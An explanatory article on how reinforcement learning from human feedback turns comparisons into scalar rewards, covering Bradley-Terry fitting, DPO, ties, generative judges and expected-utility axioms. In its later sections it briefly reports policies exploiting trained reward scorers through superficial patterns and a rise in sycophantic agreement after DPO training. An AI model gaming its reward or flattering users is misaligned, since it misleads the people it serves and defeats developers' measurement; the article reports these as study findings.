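# Scalar, multi-objective and non-Markovian rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

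## What preferences, utilities and rewards are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as clarity or tact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers use those choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers and learns from their scores, to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts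 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines ideas that developed in different fields. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces "reward" to the study of animal conditioning and the measurement of preferences to philosophy and economics. Reinforcement learning treats reward as a stable function, so that the same action in the same situation always earns the same number, but people's preferences change over time. It therefore helps to define the terms separately before asking when one can stand in for another.

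### States, actions and trajectories

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached the current state. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

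A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks its words. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on.

A Markovian reward is a number r(s, a) that depends only on the current state and action. The value of a trajectory is then its return:

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

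The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of the rewards. A utility is more general because it can assign a number u(τ) to the whole trajectory τ by any rule. Every reward function produces a utility, which is its return. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) starts from the fact that some utilities are not the return of any reward function. Such utilities are called non-Markovian.

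In standard RLHF, the difference between a reward and a utility is easy to miss. Lambert notes that the prompt is the state, the entire answer counts as one action, and the episode ends there. Because there is only one step, the reward model's score is both a reward and a utility. The two become different quantities once someone divides the output into smaller steps, such as tokens (the word pieces a model produces one at a time), sentences, turns of a conversation, or calls to outside tools.

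### A question about a dose

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller an adult can take in a day, and a judge rates five possible answers for helpfulness and safety, each from 0 to 4.

| Answer | Content | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The usual dose, the daily limit, and who should take less | 3 | 3 |
| B | The usual dose only | 2 | 1 |
| C | The same facts as A in other words | 3 | 3 |
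| D | No figures; advice to ask a pharmacist | 1 | 4 |
| E | Everything in A, plus what to do after a missed dose | 4 | 3 |

The judge prefers A to B, which is less helpful and less safe. A and C tie. The judge may be unable to rank A against D, because A is more helpful, D is safer, and the judge's values don't determine how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety. A and D are then incomparable.

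Neither option wins in a tie or in an incomparable pair, but a slight improvement to one option breaks a tie and may leave an incomparable pair unranked. E is better than A, so it is also better than C, which ties with A. If A also tied with D, E would have to beat D. But the judge still can't rank E and D, because D is still safer, so A and D are incomparable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction using fruit. Being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana is a judgement about them, whereas having no preference is the absence of a judgement.

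Mathematicians call a ranking of this kind a preorder. The notation x ≼ y means that y is at least as good as x. In a preorder, every option is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive, meaning that if x ≼ y and y ≼ z, then x ≼ z. If x ≼ y holds but y ≼ x does not, y is strictly better than x. If both hold, the options are equivalent, and if neither holds, they are incomparable. A preorder with no incomparable pairs is total.

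The forms that labellers fill in are coarser than this. Lambert reproduces a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle, so the labeller has to favour one answer. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a choice of winner before training the reward model. A labeller who cannot compare A with D has to mark something on either scale, and nobody reading the data later can tell that mark from a real preference or tie.

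### How many numbers, and attached to what

An output can be scored with a single number or with a list of numbers, one per objective. Some scores belong to the trajectory as a whole, while others can be built up from single steps. In the notation of Drago and colleagues, a utility assigns m numbers to each trajectory, and a reward assigns m numbers to each state-action pair. In both cases m can be 1 or larger, so there are four combinations.

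The thermostat needs one number, and that number comes from single steps: a point for every moment near the target temperature.

If the thermostat's owner also cares about the fuel bill but has no fixed exchange rate between comfort and money, the reward at each step is a pair of numbers, one for comfort and one for cost. Each number still adds up over the steps, but a warm, expensive evening and a cool, cheap one can be incomparable.

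A single score for a whole answer can capture some preferences that a sum of scores for its sentences cannot. If the medicine in the earlier example is a liquid, the answer's sentence on the single dose and its sentence on the daily limit can each use milligrams or millilitres. The judge cares only that both use the same unit, because a reader who confuses the units may take the wrong amount. Scoring a match 1 and a mismatch 0 ranks all four possible answers. But no sum of sentence scores can reproduce that ranking if each score depends only on the sentence's position and unit. If the first sentence earns a for milligrams and b for millilitres, and the second earns c and d, the matching answers total a + c and b + d, and the mismatched ones total a + d and b + c. Each pair of totals sums to a + b + c + d, so the matching answers cannot both beat the mismatched ones. Discounting only rescales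 c and d, so the result still holds.

The remaining combination, a reward that is both multi-objective and non-Markovian, arises if this judge also wants detail and will not trade it against consistent units. A detailed answer with mixed units and a sparse answer with consistent units are then incomparable, so a single number cannot represent the judge's preferences. The score for consistency still depends on the whole answer.

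Solving one problem does not solve the other. Giving each sentence ten scores instead of one does not fix the problem with the units, because the same sum applies to each score separately. Scoring whole answers still leaves A and D incomparable.

Whether a reward is non-Markovian always depends on how the state is described. If the state at the second sentence includes the unit used in the first, a step reward can depend on whether the two units match. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward with access to the entire history can reproduce any utility if the reward at each step equals the change in utility from that step. Such a reward needs a complete memory of the history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, also doubt that it is reasonable to learn, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

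### Trajectories, lotteries and policies

People can have preferences over single trajectories, such as preferring one answer to another. They can also rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. For example, they can judge whether getting answer A for certain is better than an even chance of E or B. They can also rank policies, which are the rules that generate the behaviour.

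Bowling and colleagues derive the ranking of policies from the ranking of lotteries. A policy in a given environment produces a distribution over histories, and one policy is preferred to another if its distribution is preferred for all sufficiently long histories. Abel and colleagues also let a designer rank policies directly or mark some of them as acceptable. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues define an objective as a total preorder over policies, and compare 17 ways of specifying objectives according to which policy rankings each can produce. They consider the whole ranking because training often fails to find the best policy, so the order among the others matters too.

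Each RLHF label records two trajectories and which one the person chose. Nobody asks labellers to compare lotteries over trajectories, and for long-running tasks nobody could, because, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) observe in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, distributions over endless trajectories contain far too much for a person to take in. People often compare fragments instead, and their choice may then reflect what they expect to happen next as well as what they saw. For example, someone who wants only to win at chess may well choose the fragment in which the opponent loses a queen. Such expectations have less influence when the labeller is judging a finished answer about a dose than when judging the opening turn of a long conversation.

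A language model samples its answers at random, so training has to compare lotteries, and a ranking of single answers does not determine how lotteries compare. Drago and colleagues give a small numerical case that fits the dose example. The judge ranks E above A and A above B. One policy gives E half the time and A half the time, and another gives E 80% of the time and B 20%. If E, A and B are worth 4, 2 and 0, the first policy averages 3 and the second 3.2. If they are worth 4, 2 and −2, the first still averages 3 but the second averages 2.8. Both sets of numbers agree with every comparison the judge could make between single answers. Which policy is better depends on how bad B is, and the ranking does not include that information.

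Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited error-free comparisons reveal only how people rank the options, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Noisy comparisons can reveal more. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and do so exactly as a model assumes, the rate of mistakes measures how far apart the options are in value. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of fitting a reward model, relies on this. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

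Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. How far the model should shift towards an answer then depends on how much better that answer scores, so a ranking of the answers is not enough. A ranking would be enough if training could reach a policy that always gives the top-ranked answer to each prompt, and if developers wanted such a policy.

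### The reward hypothesis

Much of the work on these questions responds to a claim by Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. His reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the running total of "a received scalar signal (reward)". The hypothesis therefore assumes that reward is one number rather than several, that value is summed over steps, and that lotteries are ranked by the expected value of that sum.

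Bowling and colleagues pair the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field.

The reward hypothesis does not hold for every conceivable goal. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that no Markovian reward can express some tasks, and *The Reward Hypothesis is False* adds classes of such tasks, including ones with several objectives and ones that require caution about risk. Bowling and colleagues worked out which conditions a preference must meet for the hypothesis to hold. In the most recent account, *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as a notation,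 in which a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it helps to express. RLHF uses this notation by giving each answer one number, and fits the numbers to whatever preferences the labellers have.

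## How comparisons become a single reward number

Christiano, Leike and colleagues first made the method work at scale, on simulated robots and video games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a system attempting a task. The contractors could choose the better clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, and usually took three to five seconds to decide. The researchers fitted a reward function to these answers while the system trained on it, and kept collecting comparisons as the system's behaviour changed. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most tasks. For a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula, about an hour was enough.

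Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used the same idea to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. Both teams used the same statistical model to turn choices into numbers, but Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up rewards for its individual steps, whereas InstructGPT's reward model scored a whole answer at once.

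### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, and statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams. It gives every option a score r and assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats D) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(D))) = σ(r(A) − r(D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each option an even chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

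Suppose 100 judges must each choose between two answers to the painkiller question. Answer A gives the dose, the daily limit and the exceptions, while answer D gives no figures and sends the user to a pharmacist. If 70 judges choose A, the reward gap that reproduces this split is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

A developer finds such gaps by minimising a loss. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

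which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. With the 70 votes for A and 30 for D, a gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, because the 30 votes for D become very expensive. The minimum, 0.61, is at 0.85.

If all 100 judges chose A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and no finite gap would fit best. The formula also implies that judges almost never choose the worse option when the gap is very large. Christiano and colleagues expected people to make some mistakes however obvious the choice, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under that assumption, the 70–30 split gives a gap of 0.96 instead of 0.85. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on what the developer assumes about error.

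*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula from one set of assumptions about judges. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each judge adds a personal bias to each answer's score and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between a judge's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. Using a normal distribution instead gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which makes nearly the same predictions. If A beats D 70% of the time and D beats a third answer 70% of the time, the logistic version predicts that A beats the third answer 84.5% of the time, and the normal version predicts 85.3%. Assuming that each answer has one true score restricts the model much more than choosing between the two curves does.

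In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate N unrelated scores, which takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of competing language models. It had gathered 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores.

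The reward model therefore has to rely on what answers have in common. It can learn a gap of 0.85 between the scores of A and D only if the data contain many similar pairs and the fuller answer won in about 70% of them. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the real ones, given enough data and a true score that varies smoothly with the features of the text.

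### A network with one output

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a different last layer. Developers replace the original layer, which scores every possible next token, with a small linear layer called the scalar head. This layer turns the network's internal state at the final token of the answer into one number. During training, the network scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and only the loss function combines the two scores, as the code in Lambert's textbook shows. The trained model can score a single answer without comparing it to another.

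Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every version of InstructGPT, including the one with 175 billion, because training a reward model that large was unstable. They also found that comparisons from one ranking were not independent, and when they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem and took less computation, since the network processed each answer only once.

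The related Plackett-Luce model fits the whole ranking at once. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Like Bradley-Terry, it gives each answer one score, and with only two answers the two models are the same. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert describes modelling preferences this way as, at best, compressing a reward landscape with many dimensions into a single scalar.

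### Training against the score

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer that the policy π has produced, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the language model as it was before this step. E[r(x, y)] is the average score. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

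*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different answers can get high scores that don't reflect their quality. Without the penalty, the policy may also repeat a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT's objective included another term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, because RLHF had made it worse at some standard language tasks.

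The policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Developers can't compute that sum because it covers every text the model could write, so they approximate the new probabilities with reinforcement learning.

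Suppose A and D are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.85, the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.70. This matches the judges' 70–30 split because the policy's formula then has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.5, the gap counts double and A's probability rises to about 0.84. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, at which the optimal policy would almost never give D, although 30% of the judges preferred it.

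The reference model matters as much as the votes. If it gave A only 10% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 would give A about 21% of the time, even though 70% of the votes favoured A. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins its comparison and using its output as the score, and they compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. Their argument holds when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. But the penalised objective also depends on how far apart the scores are. Halving the gap between A and D leaves their order unchanged but lowers A's probability at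 β = 1 from 0.70 to 0.60.

### What the comparisons cannot fix

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the painkiller question doesn't change the differences between the scores, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same votes and the loss stays the same. Developers could add a different constant for each prompt, and no one could tell from the data. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a change doesn't affect the optimal policy either. For a given prompt, each answer's factor exp(r/β) is multiplied by the same number, which cancels when divided by Z(x).

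The constants are therefore harmless for training, but they limit what a score can mean. If an answer about painkillers scores 3 and a poem about a goldfish scores 1, the painkiller answer isn't necessarily better for its prompt than the poem is for its own. Developers usually fix the constants by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. Comparing answers to different prompts would constrain the constants. Sun and colleagues find no inherent reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt, although datasets usually do.

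Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes the predicted votes. Doubling them, for example, raises the predicted vote for A over D from 70% to about 84%. The data therefore determine the scale, as long as judges' errors have the form that the model assumes. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

### Direct preference optimization

Since the optimal policy follows from the scores, the scores can also be worked out from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this to remove the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for r gives

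r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. It is one of the constants that cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so nobody has to compute the enormous sum. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

−log σ( β · log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β · log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] )

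Developers can minimise this loss directly on a fixed set of comparisons, so the language model never has to generate answers during training. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It was better than standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of a text, and at least as good at summarising and at answering single questions.

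DPO makes the same assumption about preferences as a scalar reward model, and the language model it trains implicitly gives every answer a single score. In the example with A and D, suppose the reference model gives each answer probability 0.50 and β = 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy gives A with probability 0.70. This implies a score of ln(0.70/0.50), or 0.34, for A and ln(0.30/0.50), or −0.51, for D. The gap is 0.85 again. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any set of Bradley-Terry scores can be written in this form, up to the constant for each prompt.

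### What the answer form leaves out

In the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors could say that they were unable to compare two clips, an option that few later forms have offered. The researchers left those pairs out of the data. They kept the pairs that contractors called equal and counted each as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. The reward function still scored and ranked the clips in the omitted pairs, using what it had learned from other pairs. The stored data did not record that a person had declined to rank them.

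A form that lets judges mark a tie but not decline to answer produces a different error. If a judge who cannot rank A against D marks them as equal, the best-fitting scores for A and D are the same. E, the improved version of A, then scores higher than D, although the judge cannot rank E against D either. Forcing a choice has the same result if undecided judges pick at random, because half the votes go each way and the best-fitting scores for A and D are again equal.

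InstructGPT's labelling form encouraged contractors to rank answers of similar quality as ties, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before fitting the reward model. The contractors also recorded whether each answer contained harmful advice, made-up facts or violent content, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

Written instructions settled many of the trade-offs in advance. While labelling the training data, contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less safe, but not in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. A would probably beat D under the labelling instructions and lose under the evaluation instructions. When two answers were harmful in different ways and the contractor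 could not tell which would do more damage, the evaluation instructions said to mark a tie, so some incomparable pairs were recorded as equal.

In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties, so that they can be used instead of dropped. A win for A has weight exp(r(A)), a win for D has weight exp(r(D)), and a tie has weight ν times the square root of their product, where ν is a number fitted to the data. Each outcome's probability is its share of the total weight. With ν = 1, two answers with equal scores tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the gap between scores widens. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds ties to DPO. In Davidson's model a tie is still evidence that two scores are close, so a tie between A and D would lead to the same error as before.

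Most developers discard the strength of a judge's preference, but Meta used it to train the reward model for Llama 2. Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so the model had to score the two responses further apart when the judge's preference was strong. In Lambert's illustration, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

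### Scalar heads and generative judges in 2025 and 2026

Several developers have recently replaced the scalar head with a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one with 235 billion parameters that is first trained to reproduce people's ratings. It then reads two answers to the same prompt, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

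The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with its two neighbours. If two answers get the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. The first answer gains 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second loses the same amount. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. The ranking is always a whole number, so this adjustment is never zero. An answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons, which NVIDIA then adjusts to favour shorter answers.

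A judge of this kind scores two answers together, so one answer's score can depend on the other, which cannot happen with a scalar head. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs all the pairwise comparisons but combines the scores in the same way. The judge in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a model from the shopping company Shopee, compares each answer with a reference answer where one exists. The reward is 1 if the new answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse.

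*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the older design, because the Chinese company DeepSeek no longer trains scalar reward models for tasks that a program cannot check. Instead, the model being trained judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek bases the training data on rubrics, which are lists of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can combine the scores for these criteria in a weighted sum.

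The written assessments must still end in a number. DeepSeek uses group relative policy optimization, which generates several answers to a prompt and adjusts the policy according to how each answer's reward compares with the others'. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a simple version for training on agent tasks, in which the update depends on an answer's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. Subtracting the average removes any constant added to all the rewards for that prompt.

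GLM-5's developers kept scalar scoring but combined it with other kinds of reward. They use fixed rules where a rule can express the requirement, together with generative judges and trained models that score the finished output. They report that the trained scorers are efficient and give consistent signals but are easier to exploit, meaning that the policy learns superficial patterns that raise its score without improving its answers. Generative judges are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

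The evidence is mixed on whether scalar or generative reward models are more accurate. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook reports that generative judges tend to trail scalar models on reward-model benchmarks. NVIDIA argues that generative judges generalise better and reduce the risk of exploitation. Size may explain part of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which compares both kinds on six benchmarks, found that scalar models scored higher at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scalar models improved only slightly when scaled to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. NVIDIA's judge is far larger than any of these models.

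Other developers use DPO and train no reward model for this stage. The Allen Institute for AI's open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are trained on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Much of the DPO data no longer comes from people comparing answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down Olmo 3's DPO pairs. In 125,000 of them, the chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, with no judge. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000 more cover conversations of several turns.

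*Olmo 3* (2025) presents this as a deliberate change of purpose, using DPO to improve the model's abilities beyond matching people's preferences. It argues that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. For the 125,000 unjudged pairs, the score implicit in the trained model reflects which answers resemble the larger model's output, so it can reward traits nobody chose. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with what users said more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the unjudged pairs alone.

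## What a single number assumes about preferences

The judge who rated the five painkiller answers could not rank A, the more helpful answer, against D, the safer one. Other judges will settle this conflict. One might add the helpfulness and safety ratings, which gives 7 for E, 6 for A and C, 5 for D and 3 for B. Another might rank by safety and use helpfulness only to break ties, which puts D first, then E, then A and C tied, then B. Although both judges care about two conflicting objectives, one number per answer can represent either ranking.

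The same holds for any total preorder on a finite set. We can score each option by counting the options that are strictly worse, so equally good options get the same score and better options get higher ones. The safety-first judge's scores are 4 for D, 3 for E, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, so this method covers all of them. A single number can therefore represent preferences even when objectives conflict, provided the judge can always settle the conflict.

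Infinite sets need a further condition, and the economist Gérard Debreu proved the general result in 1954. The safety-first ranking shows the problem if both ratings can take any value between 0 and 4. Each safety level would need its own stretch of the number line to fit all the helpfulness levels, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a different fraction. The fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the safety levels can't, so there are too many safety levels to fit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from this fact. It matters even for a model with finitely many answers, because the model can give them with infinitely many different probabilities.

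### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Scoring each option by the number of options worse than it puts the options in the right order, but the gaps between scores don't measure how much better one option is than another. Reinforcement learning compares average scores, so it needs numbers whose averages rank lotteries correctly. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist exactly when preferences satisfy four axioms. In the table, L, M and N are any lotteries, L ≽ M means L is at least as good as M, and pL + (1−p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

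| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some p the lottery pL + (1−p)N is exactly as good as M |

Completeness and transitivity together give a ranking of lotteries with no gaps and no cycles. Bowling and colleagues explain independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. Independence allows the value of a lottery to be an average over its possible results, since each result contributes separately. Continuity guarantees that, for any outcome ranked between a better and a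 worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good, which keeps all the values on a single numerical scale.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. This function is unique except for its zero and unit, so u can be multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant without changing the ranking.

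A researcher could measure this utility by asking a judge about gambles. The researcher would give E, the best answer, a utility of 1 and B, the worst, a utility of 0, then find the probability p at which the judge is indifferent between getting A for certain and getting E with probability p and B otherwise. A's utility is p, so if p is 0.9, the gap between A and B is nine times the gap between E and A. Bowling and colleagues show that every statement about the relative size of two gaps translates into a preference between gambles. For example, the gap between E and A equals the gap between A and B exactly when the judge is indifferent between A and an even chance of E or B.

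These utilities therefore include the judge's attitude to risk. The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of someone who won't risk $100 for a 10% chance of $1,000. This choice is consistent with the theorem. It means only that, if getting nothing has a utility of zero, $100 has more than a tenth of the utility of $1,000 for that person.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply the theorem to whole language models. A model gives a lottery over answers for each prompt, and a developer can prefer one model to another. They prove that the developer's ranking of models satisfies the four axioms exactly when it matches a ranking by the average of some reward r(x, y) over prompts and answers. As with Bradley-Terry scores, each prompt can have its own added constant, but all prompts must share one scale. Maximising an average reward, as RLHF does,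 is therefore right for a developer who accepts the axioms and has the right r.

### What replaces the number when an axiom fails

Philosophers and economists have criticized completeness more often than the other axioms. In their 2024 essay on the dogmas of reinforcement learning, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values such as happiness and justice, which may have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. Most of them require only that a person could fill in the missing comparisons without violating the other axioms. A scalar reward model fills them in, but in a way the judge never endorsed. The alternative is to keep several utilities and call one option better only when it scores higher on all of them.

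A single score cannot represent intransitive preferences. Suppose a judge prefers answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The score would have to satisfy u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which is impossible. A list of scores also fails if the lists are compared entry by entry or in order of priority, because both comparisons are transitive. A function that takes two answers and returns the strength of the preference between them can represent the cycle, because it doesn't give either answer a separate value. NVIDIA's judge reads two answers together, so it could represent such a cycle, but the cycle is lost when NVIDIA averages the judge's results into one reward per answer.

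Independence fails when a developer maximises one objective and sets a minimum for another, which is a common way to combine objectives. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety rating is at least 3. Always giving D, with a safety rating of 4, is better than always giving B, with a rating of 1, because B falls below the minimum. Independence then requires that replacing D with B in 30% of conversations makes the policy worse. But the developer prefers this mixture, because its average safety rating is 3.1 and its average helpfulness is 1.3 instead of 1. No utility function's average can reproduce this ranking, so the developer has to keep the reward, the second score and the threshold. The best mixture gives B exactly a third of the time, so the best policy is random. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case and show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

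People's attitudes to risk can also violate independence. In a common version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, they are choosing whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so independence requires the same choice in both.

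### Giving safety absolute priority

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if only continuity fails, people can still compare lotteries by their expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. They compare the first numbers, move to the second if the first are equal, and so on. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. Unlike the list for an incomplete ranking, this list ranks every pair of lotteries. Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list must be.

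Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. They suppose that one outcome, o†, is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Their Safety First axiom states that for any lotteries p and q over the safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero,

εo† + (1−ε)p ≺ q

Suppose F is an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose. E is better than A, and A is better than F, so continuity requires some mixture of E and F that is exactly as good as A. But any chance of F makes the mixture worse than A, and without F the mixture is just E, which is better than A, so no mixture meets the requirement.

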